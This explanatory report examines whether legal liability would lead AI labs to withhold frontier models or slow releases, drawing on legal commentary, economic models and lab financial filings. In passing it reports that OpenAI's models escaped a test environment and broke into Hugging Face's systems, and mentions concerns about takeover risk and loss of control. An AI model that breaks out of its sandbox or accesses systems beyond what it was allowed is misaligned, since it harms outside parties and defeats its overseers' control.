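# Would liability lead AI labs to withhold their most capable models and slow other releases?

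## The claim and the legal terms it uses

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build general-purpose AI models and decide who may use each one and when. Some commentators argue that liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one does to others, makes labs more cautious in that decision. The simplest version of the argument is that once millions of strangers can use a model, some of them will do harm with it, or the model will do harm while working for them, and courts may order the lab to pay. Because a more capable model can do more harm, on this view a lab that has to pay will find it cheaper to keep its strongest model inside the company and release weaker ones slowly.

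That argument contains two predictions. The first is that labs will withhold their best models from the public, and the second is that they will release less capable models later than they otherwise would. Either could come true without the other. A lab might withhold its strongest model and release the next most capable one on the usual schedule, or it might release everything it trains after a few extra months of testing. Withholding would show up as a wider internal-public gap, the difference in capability between a lab's best internal model and the best model the public can use. Slower release would show up as a longer wait between the end of training and the launch. Labs have many reasons for a longer wait, so it is hard to attribute it to fear of lawsuits.

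### Ways of releasing a model

General release means making a model available to the public or to any paying customer, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT. Its two forms differ greatly in how much control the lab keeps. In closed-source release, a term the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan uses in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), users reach the model through a website or a programming interface, and the lab can watch for suspicious requests and cut off a customer. In open-source release, the lab posts the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, for anyone to download. Users can then strip out the safeguards, and the lab cannot take the model back. So a lab worried about paying for misuse could choose closed-source release instead of withholding the model.

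One of those options is restricted release, which means giving a model only to selected outside organisations. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos, which was available only to a limited number of partners through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model for its own work, whether or not outsiders also have access. For example, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80% of the company's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

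Withholding means keeping a trained model from general release, whether the lab uses it only internally or shares it with a few partners. Some of this is ordinary practice. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, report that labs use their most powerful systems internally for months before releasing them to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, predicts that the most advanced future systems will also be used inside the labs first. A delay of some months is therefore not evidence that liability led a lab to withhold a model. The claim holds only if liability lengthens the delay or makes it permanent.

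### Kinds of liability

Negligence is liability only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented. Suppose a lab releases a model without checking whether it will help someone break into a hospital's computers, a check other labs run routinely, and someone then uses the model to break in. The hospital could argue that the lab was negligent. If the lab had run the check and added sensible safeguards, it would have a good defence even if the attack had still succeeded. Porcaro (2026) explains in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that most American liability for accidents works this way.

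Strict liability is liability for harm even where the defendant took every reasonable precaution. In Porcaro's example, a firm that blasts a tunnel with dynamite pays for damage from flying debris however carefully it laid the charge, because some risk remains even when everyone is careful. Porcaro proposes that American courts treat advanced AI the same way, covering the testing of a model as well as its use. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thought courts were unlikely to go that far under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, plaintiffs would have to show that a lab was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded a model. Ramakrishnan likewise describes ordinary negligence as the only kind of accident liability that clearly applies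 to AI developers today.

Under negligence, a lab can protect itself from liability by being careful, so a careful lab may have little further reason to hold a model back. Under strict liability, a careful lab has fewer accidents but still pays for those that happen, so it also has a reason to reduce the risky activity itself by serving fewer users or offering them a weaker model.

Product liability is a maker or seller's legal responsibility for harm done by a defective product. For example, the maker of a toaster pays when a faulty thermostat burns down a kitchen. In the United States, some product liability rules are strict, meaning they apply regardless of fault, and others depend on fault. Whether an AI model counts as a product there is less certain than much of the commentary suggests. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a column on the industry's legal troubles, describes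 the early lawsuits as treating chatbots as products, but Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that EU law will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026.

Product liability applies to the commercial sale or distribution of a product, so by Ramakrishnan's account it does not cover internal deployment, whereas negligence does. This difference matters for a lab choosing between release and internal use.

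### Who has said what

The best-known recent statement of this claim comes from David Sacks, who chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Sacks replied in a post that The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quoted at length on 13 September. He told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, and to stop presenting the idea as altruism. He wrote that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. He also pointed to an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that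 hosts AI models and tools. After that, he thought it "simply good business" for the labs to "trade some raw power for reliability and predictability".

This supports only part of the argument. Sacks made a claim about what kind of model a lab should want to build, and did not say that liability would lead a lab to withhold a finished model. He also named a cause besides liability, since in his view customers already punish models that behave unpredictably. And he had a political reason to present the existing legal threat as strong. Constantin reports that he wanted the labs to stop asking for an approval process that would supersede product liability. In the same month he told CBS News, for *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that worry about AI harming people was "becoming a panic". That is hard to reconcile with his claim of massive exposure, which requires a real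 chance of massive harm.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, published in AI Futures Notes around the end of June 2026, comes closer to the claim about withholding. It is from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The author opposes delaying public release while development and internal use continue at full speed, because a large gap between internal and public deployment might raise the risk of an AI takeover. The author lists liability for substantial harm among the policies that could widen this gap, worrying that it could delay public deployment "while not affecting internal deployment given it doesn't cause direct harm". The note contains little else about liability. It does not separate the best model from weaker ones or estimate the delay, and the author is "far from confident" that such policies do more harm than good.

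The premise about direct harm was already open to dispute. In January 2025, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, argued that merely possessing a powerful model or using it internally can endanger the public, for instance if the model is stolen. In the Hugging Face break-in, weeks after the AI Futures note, a lab's internal testing harmed an outside company.

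Ramakrishnan makes the most careful version of this claim by a legal scholar. He writes that strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities may distort developers' choices about "whether and how to make models' powerful functionalities available". Those choices include withholding the functionalities ("whether") and restricting or slowing their release ("how"). But he makes this point specifically about strict liability, while arguing for relying on negligence instead.

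Older and broader warnings are about who would be able to build models. In April 2024, Willison (2024) quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who argued that if the creators of general-purpose models were liable for harmful uses, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could create them. This prediction does not cover what those businesses would do with their models.

Many writers agree that lawsuits could cost the labs a great deal, but expect responses other than withholding or delaying models. Calo expects negligence law to push labs towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, from the American free-speech group FIRE, predicts that developers facing broad liability will restrict what their chatbots can tell people, starting with practical advice on subjects such as household chemicals. VandeHei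 and Allen expect company lawyers to press executives to speak less openly about danger, because a public warning can later serve as proof that the lab knew about it. RedState's opinion piece *Are AI Companies Warning Us About AI, or Negotiating With Government?* (2026) suggests that the prospect of ruinous damages gives the labs a motive to seek a new arrangement with the state. A lab could do all of these things and still release its best model on time, so the claim also requires withholding or delay to be a cheaper way of avoiding lawsuits than the alternatives.

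### What "liability alone" can mean

Much of the debate concerns whether liability could do its work alone, and people use the phrase in two senses.

One proposal is to rely on liability without other regulation. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked witnesses, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" One of them, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, replied that litigation can take a decade or more, and Hawley answered that the threat of it is powerful in itself. Marcus (2026) recalls the exchange in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*. He complains that Sacks and the investor Joe Lonsdale now use liability as an argument against regulation, although aviation has both, and says that Hawley now wants both too. The delay Marcus describes does not settle how labs behave, because a company may act today on a judgment it expects in ten years. Ramakrishnan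 makes a more fundamental objection, that fear of liability discourages labs from investigating and disclosing risks that, for now, they are best placed to find. He concludes that liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

No lab works under liability alone in this sense. The AI Futures note lists California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a transparency report before they release a frontier model. It also describes US government restrictions on the release of two models in 2026, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6. A lab that held back a model under such conditions may have been obeying the government rather than avoiding liability.

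In the other sense, "alone" means that the lab pays the whole cost itself, with no insurer, customer or government taking a share. The economic argument for withholding depends on this, because a lab has less reason to avoid a cost that others will cover. Insurers may cover some of it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies, held by AI developers and by the businesses that use their models, to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far. That expectation may not extend to much larger losses. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in Reason's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* (2023), warned that AI companies might be unable to get liability insurance, in which case only the richest could insure themselves.

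Customers may pay as well. VandeHei and Allen expect substantial penalties for companies whose AI agents run out of control, even if those companies only bought the technology. Governments can also reduce the lab's share of liability by changing the law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a safe harbour, which is legal protection from some claims in return for meeting a set standard. It would protect labs from lawsuits over customers' misuse but leave them liable for harm from their own internal use. A lab would therefore gain some protection by releasing a model but none by keeping it for internal use, which is nearly the reverse of the incentive the claim describes.

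Even with no insurer or safe harbour, the lab might not pay in full. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that shareholders can lose only what they invested, and that no fund could compensate for a catastrophe. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it owes. Victims bear the unpaid part of the harm, and that part gives the lab no financial reason to be careful.

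### How strong the claim is

People who agree that liability affects release can mean different things. The strongest version of the claim is that a lab would withhold its best model solely to avoid paying damages, even if customers were waiting, no government order prevented release and the lab had no safety doubts of its own. None of the statements above goes that far. AI Futures says liability "could" delay release, Ramakrishnan writes that strict rules "may" distort choices, and Sacks gives market pressure equal weight.

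A more modest version of the claim treats liability as a contributing cause, which lengthens a delay or tips a close decision. Sacks's post fits this version, and the work of Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, may too. In the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, the podcast's host credits Weil with the view that liability law may be the best tool for shaping AI developers' decisions. But liability could also succeed as such a tool by leading labs to improve their safeguards, without causing them to withhold or delay models.

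It is also possible that liability hardly matters, because labs have other reasons to withhold models and strong reasons to sell them. One motive for withholding is purely commercial. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* describes how a lab with a narrow lead might keep its best model to build products that its rivals cannot match. The article adds that this would probably destroy the lab's income from selling access to models, and that Altman has disavowed the idea. Safety is another motive. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, worried about losing control of the models, have debated whether to keep some unreleased ones for internal use only. The article's mention of liability comes from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who called the civil and criminal liabilities that labs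 would face for damage "incredible".

One prediction could be right and the other wrong. Liability could add weeks of legal review to every routine launch but have little effect on whether a lab releases its strongest model, since governments and worried staff also pay attention to that model. The causes are especially hard to separate for the strongest models. If a model can do more damage, a court might award a larger sum, but the lab's own researchers are also more alarmed and the government is more likely to step in, and each of these would be a reason to withhold the model. The best evidence would come from cases where the danger is the same but the legal rule differs, such as a single model facing strict liability in Europe and negligence in the United States.

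## The release decision as a calculation

A lab that cares only about money will withhold a finished AI model if release would cost more in expected lawsuits than it would earn. The calculation below is a simple illustration of that comparison. It is not taken from published work, and its dollar figures are invented.

### When withholding pays

Suppose a lab has finished training a model and will use it internally in any case. It has to decide whether to offer the model to the public as well. The decision depends on three amounts:

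- R is the extra profit from general release, mostly from subscriptions and from businesses that pay to use the model.
- D is what release gives away to rivals, who can study the model's answers and use them to train their own.
- L is the expected liability that release adds, meaning the size of the possible legal bills multiplied by how likely they are.

Internal use has a value, V, because the model helps the lab's staff with their work. It also has an expected liability, K, because it can harm outsiders, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in. The lab expects to gain V − K + R − D − L if it releases the model and V − K if it withholds it. V − K appears in both, so the lab expects to gain more by withholding only if L is greater than R − D.

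A lab can use a model internally and sell it at the same time, so the model's value inside the company is not in itself a reason to withhold it. If D is greater than R, liability makes no difference to the decision, because the lab would withhold the model even if nobody could sue.

### How large the liability has to be

L can be broken down further as p × s × min(H, W). Here p is the chance that release leads to a disaster, and min(H, W) is the smaller of H, the harm in dollars, and W, the most the lab can pay. The remaining term, s, is the average share of the harm that courts charge to the lab. If s is 0.5, for example, courts might make the lab pay after half of such disasters and blame someone else after the rest.

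Suppose R − D is $10 billion, s is 0.5 and W is $500 billion. The table gives the chance of disaster above which the lab would do better to withhold the model.

| Harm from the disaster | Average bill if it happens | Withholding pays if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $5 billion | never |
| $50 billion | $25 billion | 40% |
| $125 billion | $62.5 billion | 16% |
| $500 billion | $250 billion | 4% |
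| $16 trillion | $250 billion | 4% |

A $10 billion disaster never justifies withholding in this example. Even if the disaster were certain, the lab would expect to pay $5 billion and still earn $10 billion from release. The last row has the same threshold as the one above it because the lab cannot pay more than $500 billion.

Two of the harms in the table are based on real disasters. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States, and suggests that an AI-caused disaster could be worse than either. If the lab in the example could pay for a $16 trillion disaster, withholding would make sense at any chance of disaster above 0.125%, rather than above 4%.

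The answer also depends on how courts divide the blame. Suppose they always hold the lab liable for half of the harm and assign the rest to someone else, such as the person who misused the model. The limit on what the lab can pay then applies only to its half, so L becomes p × min(s × H, W). For a disaster costing $1 trillion or more, the lab would pay the full $500 billion every time, and the threshold would fall from 4% to 2%. For harms up to $500 billion, both formulas give the same result.

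The lab's share could change with the law. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh use a formal model to compare liability for AI developers with liability for operators, the businesses that run AI systems. They find that the better choice may change as the technology develops, and that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the systems. Moving most of the liability to operators would weaken the case for withholding. If the lab's share fell to 0.1, for example, even the largest disaster would have to be more than 20% likely for withholding to be worthwhile.

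### When delay pays

A lab can also wait. Each month of waiting costs it some profit, but it can use the time to test the model and improve its safeguards, which lowers the chance of disaster. It should wait another month if the resulting fall in L is greater than the month's lost profit.

Suppose the chance of a very large disaster is 3%. L is then $7.5 billion, which is less than $10 billion, so the lab would not withhold the model. But if a month's delay costs $1 billion and cuts the chance by 0.5 percentage points, it saves $1.25 billion in expected liability, and the lab is better off waiting. If a second month would cut the chance by only another 0.3 points, it would save $0.75 billion, and the lab would not wait any longer. Liability can therefore delay a release, in this case by one month, even when it is too small to prevent it.

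The option to delay also makes withholding slightly less likely. A lab facing a 4.05% chance of disaster would withhold the model if it had to decide immediately. A month of work would lower the chance to 3.55%, and release would then be worth a little more than it cost.

All of this assumes that waiting makes the model safer. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic study of how to regulate new technologies, distinguishes between what a firm learns as time passes and what it learns by scaling up a technology. If a lab discovers most misuse by watching its customers, it will learn little by withholding the model, so liability gives it less reason to wait.

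*Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) treats the same choice more generally. In its model, a firm does not know whether its product is dangerous. It can pay for tests that gradually reveal the answer, and then either launch the product or abandon it. It pays a penalty only if the product does damage, and the penalty is capped below the full cost of the damage. The firm gains from launching if its profit exceeds the chance of damage multiplied by the penalty. This condition has the same form as the release condition above.

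With no liability, this firm launches immediately without testing. With a penalty, it may test first, and it abandons the product if the results are bad enough. So liability can, in principle, cause both delay and withholding. But Poggi and Strulovici show that even under the highest possible penalty, the firm tests too little and launches on weaker evidence of safety than would be best for society. This result holds only if the possible damage, relative to the benefits of launching, is worse for society than for the firm, which is plausible when the firm cannot pay for all the damage.

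Their firm differs from an AI lab in two important ways. Its tests reveal danger but do nothing to reduce it, whereas a lab can fix some of the problems it finds. The firm also has no rivals, so it doesn't lose customers while it tests.

In one respect, the limit on what a lab can pay encourages safety spending. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes an argument that limited assets make this spending cheaper, because a firm might otherwise lose the same money in court. The effect is small for the lab described here. With a 4% chance of disaster and a 50% chance of having to pay if one happens, the lab has a 2% chance of losing everything. A dollar spent on safety therefore costs it about 98 cents.

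### Why weaker models may come out faster

A less capable model can usually do less damage. Suppose such a model would earn $3 billion and has a 1% chance of contributing to a $20 billion disaster. With s still at 0.5, the expected liability is $100 million, so the lab has no reason to withhold the model. If a month's delay costs $300 million, the lab has no reason to wait either, because even removing the risk would save only $100 million.

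If rivals already sell something similar, release tells them little that they don't know, so D is small, although competition lowers R as well. The lab's liability doesn't necessarily fall too. A criminal who would have used a rival's model might use this lab's instead, and the victim would then sue this lab. So release could add a good deal to the lab's legal risk while adding little to the total harm.

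For weaker models, most of the legal cost could come from frequent, smaller claims, such as those over bad advice from a chatbot, rather than from rare disasters. If the lab expects to pay $500 million for such claims, and a month of extra work would halve that amount, the delay would save $250 million. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what else the lab has to sell during that month.

If the lab's best model is already on sale, many customers will use it while they wait for the weaker, cheaper one. Delaying the weaker model by a month might then cost only $100 million, and the lab should wait. If the lab has withheld its best model, the weaker one is its only new source of sales. Customers who cannot get it may go to a rival, so the same delay might cost $300 million, and the lab should release the model immediately. In this example, withholding the best model makes the lab release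 the weaker one sooner, so the predicted withholding would work against the predicted slowing of other releases.

This need not happen. If the expected claims were $1 billion instead of $500 million, a month's delay that halved them would save $500 million, and the lab would delay the weaker model even while withholding its best one. Liability produces both effects only if it is high for both models and the lab can reduce the weaker model's liability by waiting.

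Some AI researchers expect labs to keep their strongest models and sell weaker ones, but for reasons other than liability. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews that asked whether labs would release models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models internal and only 20% expected public release. One predicted that labs would withhold their largest models and sell cheaper ones made by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. This participant reasoned that the large models would be uneconomical to offer (a low R) and that rivals could distil them too (a high D).

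*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) suggests another way liability could favour weaker models. Developers may concentrate on applications that carry little liability for them, either because the application is low-risk or because the business deploying it bears most of the risk. A lab that did this would put more effort into its safer products and might well release them faster.

### Assumptions that could fail

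The release condition assumes that internal use is the same whether or not the lab releases the model. But serving the public takes a lot of computing power, which a lab that withheld the model could use for its own research. If the extra internal use were worth $4 billion after subtracting the expected cost of any accidents it caused, release would be worth $6 billion more than withholding, and the threshold for a very large disaster would fall from 4% to 2.4%. If the expected cost of those accidents exceeded the benefit of the extra use, the threshold would rise above 4%.

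The calculation also treats a 1% chance of losing $500 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $5 billion. Managers whose careers and savings depend on the company may see the gamble as worse. If they gave each dollar of expected liability twice the weight of a dollar of profit, they would withhold the model at a 2% chance of disaster. This caution would be stronger at a company that one lawsuit could destroy.

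Punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, could change the result for smaller disasters. The Cognitive Revolution describes a proposal by Gabriel Weil to use them to charge companies for the size of the risks they irresponsibly create, as well as for the harm that happens. Suppose a $10 billion accident revealed that the lab had risked something far worse, and the court set the bill at $500 billion. If the lab expected to lose half of such cases, withholding the model would pay if the chance of such an accident were above 4%. Without punitive damages, withholding would never pay. Smaller accidents are presumably more common than very large ones. However, Weil's proposal targets irresponsible risks, so a lab might avoid the punishment by taking better precautions and still release the model.

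A disaster could also damage the lab's reputation, whatever the courts decide. If the lab would lose $50 billion in business, the threshold for withholding a model that might cause a very large disaster falls only from a 4% chance to about 3.3%. For a $10 billion disaster, however, withholding now pays if the chance is above about 18%. Reputation therefore matters most where the legal bill would be small. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which motive led a lab to withhold a model, because a lab that feared losing customers would behave much like one that feared lawsuits.

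Finally, the lab may be able to pass the cost of liability on to its customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides an AI model to other businesses and negotiates its fees with them. Making the provider liable directly increases safety spending but indirectly reduces it, and either effect can be larger. In one case, the provider charges higher fees, and safety spending and profits stay the same. If customers covered 60% of the expected liability in this way, the chance of a very large disaster would have to exceed 10%, rather than 4%, before withholding the model made financial sense.

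### Competition between labs

So far R and D have been fixed numbers, but both depend on what rivals do. A lab that waits may lose customers to a rival that releases first. Friedman argues that the first company to sell a highly capable model could gain a larger market share and easier access to investment, which gives every lab a reason to hurry.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer-reviewed, examines how making firms pay for harm would affect their release dates. In its model, two firms are developing AI systems that become better and safer with time. Whichever releases first gets the larger share of the market, 70% in the main numerical example. If neither firm pays for the harm it does, both release at time 0.38, measured in abstract units. If each pays a charge equal to the harm, they wait until 0.78. The best date for society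 would be 2.64.

The charge therefore delays release, but by less than a fifth of the amount needed. It still removes 54% of the welfare loss from early release, by Qi's measure, because the first improvements in safety are the most valuable. Competition affects timing much more. Under Qi's formula, a firm with no rival would wait until 2.40 even without a charge. Adding more rivals makes every firm release even earlier.

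These results don't cover withholding, since every firm in Qi's model eventually releases its product. Qi also assumes that better AI models do less harm, whereas the argument for withholding depends on the most capable models being the most dangerous. The charge applies to every release and covers all of the expected harm. If courts charged the lab for only part of the harm, or the lab could not pay, the delay would be shorter than Qi calculates.

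*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) studies a more extreme race, in which two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do all human intellectual work. The winner gets almost everything, but a catastrophe would hurt both players equally, whoever caused it. The loss therefore drops out of each player's decision to go first, just as internal use drops out of the release condition, so a larger possible catastrophe does not slow the race.

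Liability does slow deployment in this model, because only the player that deploys the AGI has to pay. It raises how valuable the AGI must be for deploying first to be worthwhile. For example, if the AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and the loser gets nothing, Tan's formula implies that every $9 billion of liability raises the required value by $1 billion. To delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both players together, the liability would have to be twice the loss each would suffer in a catastrophe. Tan accepts that nobody could put up that much money. Smaller amounts would still have some effect, but a player that expected total dominance might decide it was worth the payment.

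Under what Tan calls private liability, a player would have to deposit the money before deployment and would lose it by deploying an AGI without independent safety certification. This also differs from an ordinary lawsuit because the penalty would not depend on a court acting after the disaster.

Danger has a different effect in other models of AI races. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, so danger can slow them down even without liability. Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold back. Withholding models could add to this problem, because rivals would know less about each other's best models.

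### Restricted release

A lab that decides against general release can still choose restricted release, which brings in less profit but adds less risk. Suppose general release would earn $10 billion but carry a 5% chance of a very large disaster. If the expected liability is $12.5 billion, the lab would expect to lose $2.5 billion by releasing the model. If restricted release would earn $3 billion and carry a 0.5% chance of the same disaster, the expected liability would be $1.25 billion, and the lab would expect to gain $1.75 billion. So a lab facing enough liability to prevent general release may still release the model to some users.

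Restricted release can also reduce later harm. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a lab whose AI can help both attackers, who look for security flaws in software, and defenders, who repair them. The lab can release the AI to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders first. Releasing it to everyone at once helps attackers more, because a defender has to write, test and distribute a repair, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. Giving it to defenders first lets them repair some flaws before attackers have the same tool.

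The model was applied to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. With two simulated security flaws, the lab's best choice was to give defenders exclusive access for 24 weeks, which lowered the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under immediate public release. With one flaw, the best period was typically about 12 weeks.

These periods are not forecasts, because the estimates of what each AI model could do came from five simulated experts, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Landolt and colleagues also chose the cost of delay from a range in which a limited period of early access was the best option, and a higher cost shortens that period. The calculation leaves out lawsuits and assumes the lab cares about defenders' losses for their own sake. Liability could give a purely selfish lab a similar reason to care, but only about the losses it expected to pay for.

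The value of early access also depends on the circumstances. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the release of downloadable AI models, accounts for whether attackers can get similar capabilities elsewhere, how many defenders the early access reaches, and whether those defenders deploy their fixes. If attackers already have a good substitute, withholding the model from them achieves little.

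*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank that uses AI to find and repair flaws in its software before an attacker can exploit them. Depending on the circumstances, the best combination of liability and timing can involve withholding the AI model, giving the bank early access, or releasing it to everyone immediately. Liability in this setting affects how hard the bank works on its defences. The paper is about which policy would be best, and does not predict what a lab would do if it had to pay for the harm itself.

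Gans also finds that more liability is not always better. Stronger incentives make the bank repair more flaws, but an attacker who expects this will hurry, and the extra spending on defence can exceed the harm it prevents. A longer period of early access reduces this problem because the attacker cannot use the model during that time. But when wide access to the model is more valuable, the best policy may combine a shorter period with weaker liability.

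## What a lab loses and gains by keeping a model inside

Under the release condition, liability leads a lab to withhold a model only if the liability exceeds the profit from release minus the value of what the lab gives away to rivals by releasing it. Labs rarely publish either amount for a single model, but company filings, press reports and interviews with researchers give some idea of both.

### The first months of sales

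Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who contributed to the US government's AI Action Plan, argued in mid-2026 that delaying a leading model's release is expensive. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he wrote that labs earn back a significant fraction of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after its broad release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Every week of delay uses up part of that period. Ball gave no figures, and he was about to join OpenAI, although he said he was not speaking for the company. He was criticizing the US government's restrictions on releases, but his reasoning applies to a delay from any cause.

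A lab that withholds a model gives up the income it could have earned from sales. The training cost should not directly affect the decision, because the lab has already spent the money and cannot get it back by withholding the model. But a lab that fails to earn back that cost has less money for the next model.

The cost of a delay depends on how rivals catch up. Suppose a model earns $1 billion a month until a rival matches it and $300 million a month after that. If the rival's own research will produce a match six months from now whatever the lab does, a two-month delay costs $2 billion, because the lab loses two of its six $1 billion months. But if the rival catches up by copying the released model's answers, the six months start only at release. The lab still gets all six and instead loses two $300 million months at the end of the model's life, which costs $600 million. Ball's argument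 fits the first case better.

A lab can lose its lead in sales in less than three months. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal chart of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's share rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after it launched GPT-6 in September, then fell back to the mid-30s by early December. The data come from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. Its customers can switch models more easily than most, so the chart probably overstates how quickly the whole market shifts.

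Anthropic's sales growth also slowed when competing models improved. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026 but rose only 45% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown partly to OpenAI's impressive new model and partly to customers' dislike of several of Anthropic's own. He also noted claims that demand is seasonally weak in those months.

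Anthropic has predicted a longer lead for its strongest model. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026) summarises a post of 2 June 2026 in which the company said that many other AI companies might have models of the same class as Claude Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The first rival model could arrive much sooner. According to *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026), OpenAI announced a model with advanced hacking abilities, for vetted users only, a week after Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April, though this does not show that the two models were equally capable.

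### Revenue and fixed computing bills

The best financial figures for Anthropic come from the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) summarise it. US securities rules require an audit of a prospectus's annual accounts, but not of its half-year figures. OpenAI is still private, so most of its figures come from press reports, including PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) and Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

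| Figure | Amount | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts, audit required | Daily Sabah |
| Anthropic revenue, January–June 2026 | $16.29 billion | Prospectus, audit not required | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic revenue, July–September 2026 | about $17 billion | Company statement | PYMNTS |
| OpenAI revenue, July–September 2026 | about $10 billion | Press reports of an investor presentation | PYMNTS |
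| OpenAI annualised revenue, end of September 2026 | close to $50 billion | Statement by its finance chief | Freedom Bunker |
| OpenAI annualised revenue, end of November 2026 | roughly $50 billion | Unnamed sources | Freedom Bunker |
| OpenAI cash spending beyond its income, 2026 | $45 billion | Unnamed sources, forecast | Channel NewsAsia |

The unaudited figures can be badly wrong. In late September, the figure circulating for OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. By 8 October it had fallen to about $50 billion, and Freedom Bunker reports that the difference came from counting partners' gross revenue.

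Labs have also promised to buy computing power for years ahead. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $630 billion in seven Anthropic contracts and reports that the company cannot cancel 70% of that amount. Tom's Hardware puts a wider set of deals at about $800 billion, a total that mixes fixed minimums with upper limits and estimates. It calculates that the five largest would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in spring 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI gave investors a spending target of $600 billion in February and $856 billion in July. The Wall Street Journal's more recent figure, relayed by Freedom Bunker, is around $750 billion by the end of the decade.

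A lab owes the non-cancellable part of these bills whether or not it releases a model, so that part is not in itself a cost of withholding, but it makes a shortfall in sales more dangerous. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) explains that Anthropic must book much of its capacity years before it knows how much customers will use. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slower growth than expected could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default.

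That pressure differs between labs. Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, by Tully's account, and its business generated cash in the first half of 2026. It could probably afford to withhold one model for a few months. OpenAI is less able to do so, having made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS. The same liability could therefore lead one lab to withhold a model and another to release a similar one.

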